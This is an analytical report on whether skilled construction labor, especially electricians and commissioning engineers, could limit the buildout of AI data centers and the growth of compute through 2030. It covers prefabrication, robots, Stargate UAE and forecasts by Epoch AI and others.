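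Cooling units also arrive with tanks, pipes and leak sensors already installed, so the crew only has to connect two pipe loops and a power feed. Some factories build frames that hold the power rails, coolant pipes and cables above the server racks.

SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 sites that use some prefabrication and expects modular designs to make up over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028. Developers who build this way have to settle the design early, which is awkward for AI companies because they often change their plans when a new generation of chips arrives. Customizing a module can add about eight weeks.

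### How much site work it saves

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that fitting out a 50 MW AI data center takes 12,000 hours of mechanical, electrical and plumbing work on site per megawatt, or 6 person-years. Moving as much of this work as possible into factories cuts the on-site total to 4,500 hours per megawatt and licensed electricians' hours by 85%. It also shortens construction from 18 to 24 months to 12 to 18 months.

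These figures come from a model, not from time sheets, and SemiAnalysis sells research on the companies that make modules. The 12,000 hours per megawatt are plausible, since YazdanPanah's estimate comes to about 17,000 for a whole building, including its foundations and frame. But Bontigui and colleagues give a peak crew of about 300 for the 50 MW building. To work 600,000 hours in the 7 to 11 months that fit-out takes, the crew would have to stay at its peak throughout and work overtime, so either the estimate of hours is too high or the estimate of the peak crew is too low.

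Equipment makers such as Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Flex advertise savings of up to 85%, but the highest figures are for the smallest parts of the job. The Flex figure comes from an executive's interview with Facilities Dive, which Construction Dive also published.

| Whose figure | Saving | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Up to 85% faster | Overhead power rails and rack enclosures |
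| Schneider Electric | 60% faster | Power and cooling modules |
| Vertiv | Up to 50% faster | Deploying a complete module |
| Flex | 30% shorter | Whole project |
| Bontigui and colleagues | About 36% shorter | Construction, excluding permits |

Amazon's prefabrication program, Project Houdini, cuts one stage of data center construction from as much as 15 weeks to two or three. It can reportedly eliminate more than 50,000 hours of electricians' work on site "per module". That is about 25 person-years, far too much for one 45-foot prefabricated skid, so the figure probably refers to a whole data hall.

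Factory-made walls don't save as much skilled labor as factory-made electrical rooms, because enclosing a building sooner lets electricians start sooner but doesn't reduce the number needed. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the developer Crusoe used about 672 prefabricated panels per building and enclosed each building in under eight weeks. The site still needed more than 9,000 workers at its peak, over twice the 4,000 that Snow gave for the largest projects, and Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract them.

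Even the full saving would relieve a shortage for only about two years. If fit-out took 4,500 hours instead of 12,000 at every data center, the same crews could install 2.7 times as much. But builders completed perhaps 60% more work in the past year than in the year before, and demand would catch up if that growth continued.

### Is the labor saved or moved?

Most of the 7,500 hours per megawatt saved on site move to a factory. If workers there do the same jobs in half the time, because they repeat one task indoors with the right tools, total labor falls from 12,000 hours per megawatt to 8,250. That is a reduction of about 31%, half the 63% reduction on site.

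Moving work from the site to a factory helps even when it doesn't reduce the total amount of work. Factory workers usually don't need an electrician's license, and they can learn a single task in weeks. They can build the electrical rooms while other crews are still pouring the foundations, and nobody has to house them in a small town near the site. Official average wages are almost the same, at $33 an hour in factories and $34 in construction, but overtime and site premiums raise the cost of an electrician on site to about $63 an hour.

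However, some of the factories are in places that may be short of workers too. Amazon's skids come from Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka. The contractor Comfort Systems builds modules in Texas and North Carolina, and the data center company Compass put a module factory next to its campus in Red Oak, Texas. SemiAnalysis expects a national shortage of electricians to begin in 2027 and to be worst in states like Texas and Ohio. Companies build near their customers partly because modules are hard to transport. A load wider than about 16 feet can need a bridge review that takes one to three weeks in each state it crosses.

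Factory capacity is another limit. Vertiv's customers wait more than a year for modules, and the big manufacturers favor large projects.

Prefabrication also does little for commissioning, which takes three to eight months and needs some of the scarcest people in the industry. A factory can test one power module, but the grid connection, generators and batteries come together only on site. Factory testing can still leave fewer faults for engineers to find there. Manufacturers aim to pass more than 95% of inspection points the first time, compared with 60 to 70% for on-site work. Some data center operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had proved unreliable. When a module fails, a field crew has to fix it, and the project can lose all the time that prefabrication saved.

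### Repeating the same building

Standard designs let crews learn from one building to the next. Doug Mouton, who worked for years with the teams that built data centers for Microsoft and Meta, said in Data Center Richness' *Scaling Data Center Construction for the AI Era* that developers can also send a standard electrical room to whichever site is ready for it. He added that steady fabrication work keeps local crews employed between stages, so they don't leave for other jobs.

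xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built its first cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days and added another 100,000 in 92. The second group took about a quarter less time, but repetition may not explain all of the gain, because the site was already running.

Simpler designs have brought larger gains. Meta took two to three years to complete its first five permanent buildings in New Albany, Ohio. It then switched to aluminum frames covered in fabric, and satellite images showed eight of these "tents" standing nine months after the company announced them. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the tents still needed power, cooling and commissioning. QTS, another data center company, used single-story steel halls to deliver the buildings for a 420 MW phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in about 11 months, compared with 18 to 20 months for a two-story concrete data center in Virginia.

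### Stargate UAE

AI companies can also build in countries where labor is easier to find. Migrants, mostly from South Asia, do nearly all the construction work in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and contractors can recruit thousands of them for a single project. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data center, with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. The crew grew from 3,500 (The Circuit, *UAE's Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S*) to more than 5,000 by December 2025 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

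The 5,000 workers in Abu Dhabi were building the first 200 MW, or 25 workers per megawatt. Abilene, at about 1.2 GW, had fewer than eight per megawatt when its workforce peaked. Some of the Abu Dhabi workers may have been preparing the rest of the campus, and contractors who pay low wages have less reason to use machines or prefabricated parts.

The huge crew has not made construction unusually fast. The project broke ground in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and the first phase was due in the third quarter of 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders had finished the phase's two buildings by early December 2026 and that commissioning was only beginning. The project had therefore taken about 19 months before commissioning, while a conventional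 American data center takes 18 to 24 months including commissioning. War may explain some of the delay.

After American and Israeli airstrikes in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), officials now expect to spread the planned 5 GW campus across the country and may put some of it underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersed and fortified sites would need more labor per megawatt, and crews would lose the benefit of repeating one design in one place.

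American export rules are a separate limit. In November 2025, the US government let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, they would use about 70 MW, or a third of the first phase's capacity. The UAE also had to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips. Power will matter more as the campus grows. At its full 5 GW, it could use power equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

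The supply of migrant workers also depends on labor practices that Western companies may find hard to defend. The UAE bans unions and strikes, and human rights groups have long reported that construction workers there go into debt to pay recruiters, wait months for wages and work in dangerous heat.

Gulf campuses are unlikely to relieve much of the pressure on American electricians before 2030. In October 2025, G42 expected that building the full 1 GW of data center capacity would take three years, and the United States now adds that much in less than two months.

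### What robots did on building sites

Contractors use robots mostly for measuring. In a 2026 survey by BuiltWorlds, a company that tracks construction technology, 45% of contractors used robots for layout and 35% for scanning finished work, while no other use exceeded 6% (*2026 Equipment & Robotics*, 2026). Only 16% used robots regularly across projects, and none called them a standard part of operations.

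BuiltWorlds (2026) also reported that the share of contractors using robots to some degree rose from 29% to 79% in a year. But according to Construction Dive (2025), BuiltWorlds' 2025 report had put active use at 46% that year, down from 65% in 2024. Swings this large probably reflect changes in the question or the sample, so these figures can't show how fast adoption is growing.

Layout robots print the plan on the floor to show crews where to put walls and equipment. Cynthia Brosque, who teaches construction robotics at Stanford, counts them and drywall-finishing robots among the real successes (Sukel 2025).

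Drilling is the best-documented use of robots on data center sites. Bolting server racks to the floor takes thousands of precisely placed holes. The toolmaker DEWALT and August Robotics say four of their robots can do in seven to nine days what takes people eight to nine weeks. *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that 12 robots had drilled 108,000 holes by January 2026. Fast Company Middle East reports that DPR, the largest American data center contractor, planned to test the system in 2026.

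The companies say the robots freed up 21,000 hours of labor in six months. That is about 10 person-years, enough to build one or two megawatts of data center. The saving per hole is 12 minutes, or about $12 of an electrician's time at $63 an hour, so labor can't account for most of the claimed drop in cost from over $60 to $20 a hole. If other crews are waiting for the floor, finishing the holes sooner matters more than the labor saved.

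Autonomous excavators are the most advanced robots doing heavy work. Bedrock Robotics has put fully autonomous ones on active projects in Texas and Nevada (Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). A manager at the contractor Sundt told ENR that they made up about 10% of "our utilization" on a job that will move 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock. Bedrock says its excavators are approaching human productivity, but The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage* notes that their reliability is still unproven. In November, the energy contractor MasTec agreed to use robotic attachments from the startup Gritt on its renewable energy sites (Thibault (2026), in *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*), but MasTec has not reported results.

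None of these machines does the work that is hardest to staff. Electricians still bend and hang conduit, pull cable, connect its ends and trace faults by hand. Pipefitters measure, fit and support pipes in crowded spaces. Machines have long made many of the welds on fabs' ultrapure gas lines by rotating an electrode around the tube, but a skilled person has to align the tubes, set up the machine and inspect the weld. A robot can more easily repeat a connection on a factory line than work in a different part of a building each time, so automation may first reach these trades through prefabrication.

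### Automation inside the fab

Chipmakers automated most routine fab work years ago. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box.

The remaining staff mainly maintain the machines and work out why chips fail. In 2024 Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, introduced a robotic arm called Dextro that does some precise maintenance on Lam's etching machines, though a technician or engineer still has to operate it. AI that spots faults in sensor data could let a few veterans in Taiwan support new fabs in several countries. That would ease one of TSMC's tightest limits before 2030, but people would still have to connect the machines to their gas lines.

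Robots have an even smaller role in running data centers. *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) describes them patrolling and monitoring conditions. Data centers employ so few permanent staff that replacing some with robots would hardly affect the supply of skilled workers.

### AI as planner and supervisor

Software already saves skilled workers time on design. According to Bontigui and colleagues, Aran Industries sells a program that reduces the electrical design of a data center from more than two months of work by several engineers to hours of computing and one engineer's review. This mainly saves engineers' time, but finishing a design sooner can also let a project order modules sooner.

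Better planning could save a lot of labor on badly run sites. An AI system that tracked every crew and delivery might have prevented some of the waiting and rework at the Vogtle nuclear plant. It would save less labor on a well-organized data center project, and any savings would depend on managers following its advice.

AI could also guide people with little training. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones while AI watches and gives them specific advice. The earlier example can illustrate the possible gain. There, a journeyman who spends a fifth of the day supervising a beginner gets 1.3 journeymen's work out of the pair. If AI halved the supervision and raised the beginner's output from 50% of a journeyman's to 70%, the pair would do the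 work of 1.6 journeymen, a hypothetical gain of 23%. Advice can prevent a wrong connection, but beginners would still need practice to develop manual skill, and licensing laws would still require a qualified person to take responsibility.

The third possibility is that AI takes over office jobs and pushes people toward the trades. This would bring in more applicants, but the number of apprenticeships is already a tighter limit than the number of applicants. Former office workers could do simple tasks after a short course, but they would not be journeymen by 2030.

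### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar go much further. They argue that once AI can automate thinking, it could start an "industrial explosion", a rapid expansion of physical production that relies first on human workers and later on robots.

In the first stage, AI directs human labor. The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average within a company, so good advice might double a typical worker's output. The most productive companies produce about three times as much as the average, so better management might triple output. Former office workers could double the manual workforce. Multiplying 2, 3 and 2 gives 12, which the note rounds to about 10. *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the note, argues that this tenfold gain could come "within a few years".

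There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so in the second stage robots take over, including making more robots. The last doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a doubling might take about a year with abundant AI labor but today's physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

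Growth would then accelerate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the number of robots, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The total would stay under six years however many doublings followed, so growth would have to hit some physical limit before then. In a third stage, machines built at the scale of atoms would replace robots.

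Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. The tenfold figure is especially doubtful because multiplying the gains for workers and companies counts some of the improvement twice, since productive companies are productive partly because they employ better workers. Productive companies also have better machines, customers and locations, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar account for equipment improving slowly, but only by reducing the gain they assume for companies.

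The second objection is that labor isn't the only constraint. Ten times as many data centers would need about ten times as many transformers and chips, much more copper and many more permits. A crew that works three times as fast would still have to wait for its transformer. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and used materials more efficiently. That argument is good over decades but much weaker over the two years it takes to build a data center. They also acknowledge that regulation and people's ability to adapt could slow the first stage. For example, workers may refuse to wear cameras all day or to take orders from software.

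The industrial explosion would begin only after AI can do most mental work, so it can't supply the electricians who build the data centers needed to reach that point. If AI gets there in 2028, AI-directed crews could start to make a difference before 2030, with gains well short of tenfold. Robots would come too late, because even if their number doubled every year from 2028, the world would have only four times as many by 2030, and hardly any of today's robots can do an electrician's work.

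## Could labor, rather than chips, power or capital, set the pace of compute scaling?

Labor alone probably won't set the pace of compute growth in the next two or three years. Chips improve every year without extra construction, and the leading AI developers can outbid others for both compute and electricians. The risk of labor becoming the limit grows if the boom lasts. If data center construction doubled every year, the number of workers it needs would double too, and by late 2029 it could occupy a third of the country's electricians. But construction on that scale would also cost more than $2 trillion a year, so money might run short first.

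### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The table compares this rate with Epoch AI's other estimates, converting doubling times to annual growth.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for frontier training runs | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Total AI compute in the world | 3.3 times | Since 2022 |
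| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Compute of the largest data center | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| Power of the largest data center | 2.3 times | Since mid-2024 |

The total in Epoch AI's chip database has grown faster than recent sales because sales jumped about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total's growth will fall toward that rate. It may already be close, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

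Construction has to keep pace with growth in power more than growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, while its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power doubles every ten. Compute per unit of power therefore rises about 40% a year, which matches the rate at which chips become more energy-efficient. An owner who replaces old chips with new ones can get more compute from the same power supply, though denser racks may need new cooling.

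Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three factors. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the speed of each chip by 1.41, and the length of the run by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Only adding chips clearly requires more buildings, and not always, because a developer can sometimes use chips that are already running elsewhere.

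Developers have little reason to train a model for more than about nine months, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate, which would require more construction.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power and added an allowance for servers, cooling and other equipment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives a lower figure of 21 GW for 2025. It also cites forecasts by the research institute RAND of 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030.

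### What forecasters say about workers

Forecasts of compute rarely treat labor as a separate limit. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four other limits: power, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays as chips pass results to one another). It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was likely to become the limit first, allowing runs 1,000 to 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, followed by chips, which would allow runs 5,000 to 250,000 times the size.

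The study mentions workers only in passing, noting that staff need special training to build packaging plants and that new fabs require "highly specialized labor". But its projections partly account for labor limits. It assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, and a utility that promises new connections presumably expects to find lineworkers. For chips, it used recent and planned expansions of packaging capacity, which ranged from 30% to 100% a year. These methods reflect labor limits that companies had already encountered or planned for, but not a worsening shortage.

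Estimated limits based on industry plans have also turned out too low. The 2024 study's central estimate was that American AI data centers would have about 30 GW of power in 2030. The world's AI chips needed that much by the end of 2025. The second figure is global, but the buildout has been faster than utilities expected. Forecasts of the country's supply of electricians may be too low for the same reason, since they are also based on how the industry behaved before the boom.

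Later forecasts focus on the same few limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says that growth could slow because of a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, or supply bottlenecks in areas such as chips and energy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, mentions data and energy. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency listed grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable.

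These lists omit workers, which is some evidence that labor matters less, but forecasters also tend to model what they can measure. Chipmakers report sales and utilities publish their connection queues, but nobody counts the engineers who can commission a gigawatt data center.

### Who ranks labor first

Two of Microsoft's leaders have given different answers. Brad Smith, its president, said in 2025 that a shortage of electricians was the biggest problem slowing its American data centers, and he called for a national effort to train more. That November, chief executive Satya Nadella said the biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings near it, and that chips might sit in storage with nowhere to plug them in. Both could be right, since a building can be unfinished for lack of electricians, transformers or a grid connection. Managers who have already secured power for a site will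 mostly notice the missing electricians.

Others who put labor first tend to sell something related to it. YazdanPanah ranked people ahead of power in an article for Chmura, which sells labor market software that developers use to choose sites. Yue, who calls skilled labor the biggest constraint on fabs, works for a construction company. *Speed to Power*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a weaker claim. It calls the shortage of electricians "a key bottleneck", but this is one item in a policy agenda that is mainly about energy. The firm invests in AI companies, which would benefit if taxpayers paid for electricians' training.

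The argument that the grid is the main constraint rests on longer waits for connections. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the main problem is connecting new data centers and power plants to the grid, rather than a lack of energy. The median wait for a power plant to connect has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. The magazine belongs to the payments company Stripe and generally favors making it easier to build, but it has no obvious stake in whether delays are blamed on a shortage of electricians or on grid studies.

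A third group expects developers to solve most of these problems with money. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem* (2025) argues that power shortages will add months to construction, not years. AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power they use, so a developer that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity. Developers can buy small turbines that cost more but arrive sooner, build off-grid solar, or agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Epoch AI sells research and advice, and according to its website, leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work. A forecast that scaling can continue may please such clients, but it has also published less welcome conclusions about how long the growth can last.

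The essay doesn't discuss worker shortages, but some of its solutions would also save labor. It cites an estimate that data centers could find 76 GW of spare capacity on the existing grid if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. Building 76 GW of new power plants would take about 95,000 person-years at the rate for the gas plant described earlier, or 456,000 at CSIS's average rate for all power plants. Data centers that used spare capacity would still need substations and cables, but far fewer construction workers. Off-grid solar would need more construction workers.

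The argument about cost applies even more strongly to construction labor, which accounts for only 2 to 5% of a data center's cost, though spending more can't quickly produce more specialists.

Capital has limits too. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance than a year earlier. Together, these rates give growth of 2.5 times a year, which is how fast the compute of new chips has grown. Compute growth will therefore slow if spending can't keep rising by 70% a year. This doesn't prove that capital sets the pace, because companies also spend less when they can't get chips or finished buildings, as with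 Microsoft's $5 billion cut.

### A late buildout or a slower one

A labor shortage can delay compute in two ways, with very different long-term effects. Suppose AI power capacity would double every year with enough workers. In the first case, a shortage makes every site open six months late, and the delay never gets longer. Capacity at any date is then 29% lower than it would have been, but it still doubles every year.

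In the second case, the workforce can't expand fast enough, and capacity grows only 1.7 times a year. The time it takes to grow tenfold is:

Years to grow tenfold = ln(10) / ln(growth per year)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At a growth rate of 2, tenfold growth takes 2.303/0.693, or 3.3 years. At 1.7, it takes 2.303/0.531, or 4.3 years. The gap in capacity widens over time. After five years at the slower rate, capacity would be 14 times its starting level instead of 32 times, which is less than half as much.

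The effect on compute is smaller because chips would keep improving even if electricians were scarce. The table assumes that chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year. For frontier training, it assumes that a shortage reduces annual growth by the same 15%.

| Measure | Growth without a shortage | Years to grow tenfold | Growth with a shortage | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
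| Power capacity | 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Total AI compute | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.38 | 2.7 |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 1.4 | 4.25 | 1.6 |

A shortage that delays a tenfold rise in power by a year would therefore delay a tenfold rise in total compute by about five months and in frontier training compute by about two months. Growth of 1.7 times a year would still be very fast. RAND's forecasts of 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030 imply almost exactly that rate, so even its highest forecast doesn't require capacity to double every year.

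The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. If a six-month delay built up over a single year, capacity would grow only 1.4-fold that year before returning to its old rate. Someone with only that year's figures might conclude that growth had slowed permanently. The difference shows up later in building times. For capacity to keep growing 1.7-fold a year instead of doubling, delays would have to lengthen by nearly three months every year. A site that takes 24 months to build now would take about 35 months four years later.

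So far the evidence looks more like a mild version of the first case. Some data centers have probably opened late for lack of electricians, but there is little sign that delays are lengthening everywhere. Epoch AI's expected dates for the largest sites held up well during 2026. In June, it expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July, and by November it estimated 1.5 million. In both months, it expected Meta's Louisiana campus to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, though that date may be too optimistic.

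Rich companies in a hurry are building these projects, so they would be among the last to be delayed by a labor shortage. A broader sample would be a better test. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a tracker that now covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. If delays were growing by three months a year, building times at those sites should rise noticeably within two or three years.

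### Three more doublings

The second case becomes more likely the longer fast growth lasts. If capacity doubles every year, the amount builders add each year also doubles. The workforce must then double every year too, unless each megawatt takes fewer hours of labor. Expanding apprenticeships could not sustain that growth for long.

American builders now add an estimated 7 to 8.5 GW of data center capacity a year. Three doublings would bring that to 56 to 68 GW a year in late 2029. At CSIS's labor rate, this would take 50,000 to 62,000 electricians, or 6 to 8% of the trade, and data center builders could probably hire that many away from other work. At the high estimate, it would take 240,000 to 296,000 electricians, or 29 to 36% of the trade, and the shortage would be severe. Even a 50% increase in new apprentices from 2027 would add the equivalent of about 37,000 journeymen by 2030.

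The real number is likely lower, because builders completed perhaps 60% more work in the past year, not 100% more. Three more years of growth at that rate would require 15 to 19% of the country's electricians at the high estimate. Prefabrication would reduce that share further, since it can move most of the electricians' hours into factories.

AI capacity can double while construction grows by 60%, because AI can take a growing share of new data centers. At the end of 2023, AI used only about 8% of North American data center capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the 2024 Epoch AI study. As AI's share approaches 100%, its capacity can grow only as fast as construction does.

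Three more doublings would strain the other inputs at least as badly as labor. At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, building 56 to 68 GW of AI data centers a year would cost $2.1 trillion to $2.6 trillion annually, or 6 to 8% of US GDP. The country would add more than 100 GW in three years, which is more than the total that Epoch AI considered an aggressive assumption for American AI in 2030. Labor would be very scarce, but whether it would be the binding constraint depends on which labor estimate is right. Investors would probably balk at the cost before electricians ran out at CSIS's rate, but electricians could run out first at the high estimate.

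Specialists could run short sooner, because there are so few of them to begin with. Growth in the capacity added each year equals growth in the number of workers multiplied by growth in output per worker. If the number of commissioning engineers rose 25% a year, each would have to handle 36% more capacity every year for construction to grow 1.7 times a year. Standard designs and factory testing might make that possible for a few years. If they didn't, a shortage of commissioning engineers alone could hold growth below 1.7 times a year, however many electricians there were.

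### How one shortage hides another

A delay caused by late equipment can look like a labor shortage. Suppose a site's main transformer arrives six months late. If the contractor keeps 500 idle workers on the payroll until then, it wastes 250 person-years, enough to build about 50 MW of data center at CSIS's rate. If it sends them to another project, they may not be free when the transformer arrives, and the owner then has to wait for electricians. A survey might record that second delay as a labor shortage, even though the late transformer caused it.

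An equipment shortage can also be partly a labor shortage. Workers wind the coils of large transformers largely by hand, and it takes them years to become good at it. A forecaster who lists "power equipment" as the limit is therefore including a shortage of workers in the transformer industry.

When chips are scarce, a shortage of builders can go unnoticed. The total compute of each year's new chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year while energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4, so the power those chips need grows by a factor of about 1.8. If builders can increase their output at that rate, they can house every chip that TSMC and the memory makers supply. If chip production suddenly grew faster, as the new packaging plants and memory fabs might allow, a shortage of electricians could appear within months, even if none had left the trade.

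When developers remove one limit on new data centers, another can take its place. Suppose a region has chips for 10 GW of new data centers, crews for 9 GW and power for 8 GW. Power is the binding constraint, so hiring more electricians would not add capacity. Developers then install gas turbines that supply another 3 GW. Crews would now be the limit at 9 GW, but the turbines also need electricians and pipefitters, so the crews can finish only 8.5 GW of data centers, 0.5 GW more than before. If developers bring in enough workers for 12 GW, chips become the limit at 10 GW.

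This is one reason the ranking dispute is hard to settle. In the example, the tightest constraint changes from power to labor once the turbines arrive, and different regions can be at different stages at the same time. The limits are also less rigid in practice, because developers can pay for factory-built electrical rooms when electricians are scarce, or accept less efficient turbines when the best ones are sold out.

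### Frontier training goes first

A labor shortage that slowed growth in the world's total compute might not slow growth in the largest training runs for several years. The five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10 to 15%, according to Epoch AI. These developers can grow by taking over compute that others would have used. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1, which was already running, gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

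Developers can also move chips from serving customers to training. The 2024 Epoch AI study assumed that a company could devote up to 80% of its compute to training when it began a large run. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW, at most about half of what the world's AI chips could draw at the end of 2025. Most of those chips belong to other companies or are busy, but the comparison shows that a few huge training runs don't require the world's total capacity to double every year.

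When crews are scarce, a company with several sites under construction can send the best ones to the site its next model needs. It can also spread a training run across several regions. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. At the earlier estimates of 4,700 to 8,100 workers per GW at peak, a single 10 GW campus could need 47,000 to 81,000 people. Each of the dozen sites would need about 3,900 to 6,800, and the sites would not all have to peak at the same time.

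A labor shortage would therefore affect the compute for serving users (inference) sooner, along with smaller AI companies and the builders of homes and offices. Customers would notice higher prices, usage limits or slower answers. Some of this is already happening for reasons other than labor. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Better chips offset part of the shortfall. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

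Developers can't neglect their customers for long, because revenue from inference helps pay for the next training run. They also have limited room to increase their share of the world's compute. In an Epoch AI example, the top two developers start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. At those rates, their share would double in about two and a half years, reach around 80% within five, and hit 100% after 5.6.

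If a labor shortage cut growth in the world's compute from 3 times a year to 2.55, the same 15% reduction as before, the two companies could still quadruple their compute each year at first. But they would hold 100% of the world's compute after only 3.6 years, and they would have to slow down before then because other companies won't give up all their chips. A shortage that began in 2027 might therefore have little visible effect on frontier models until around 2030, when the leading developers' compute could no longer grow faster than the world's total.
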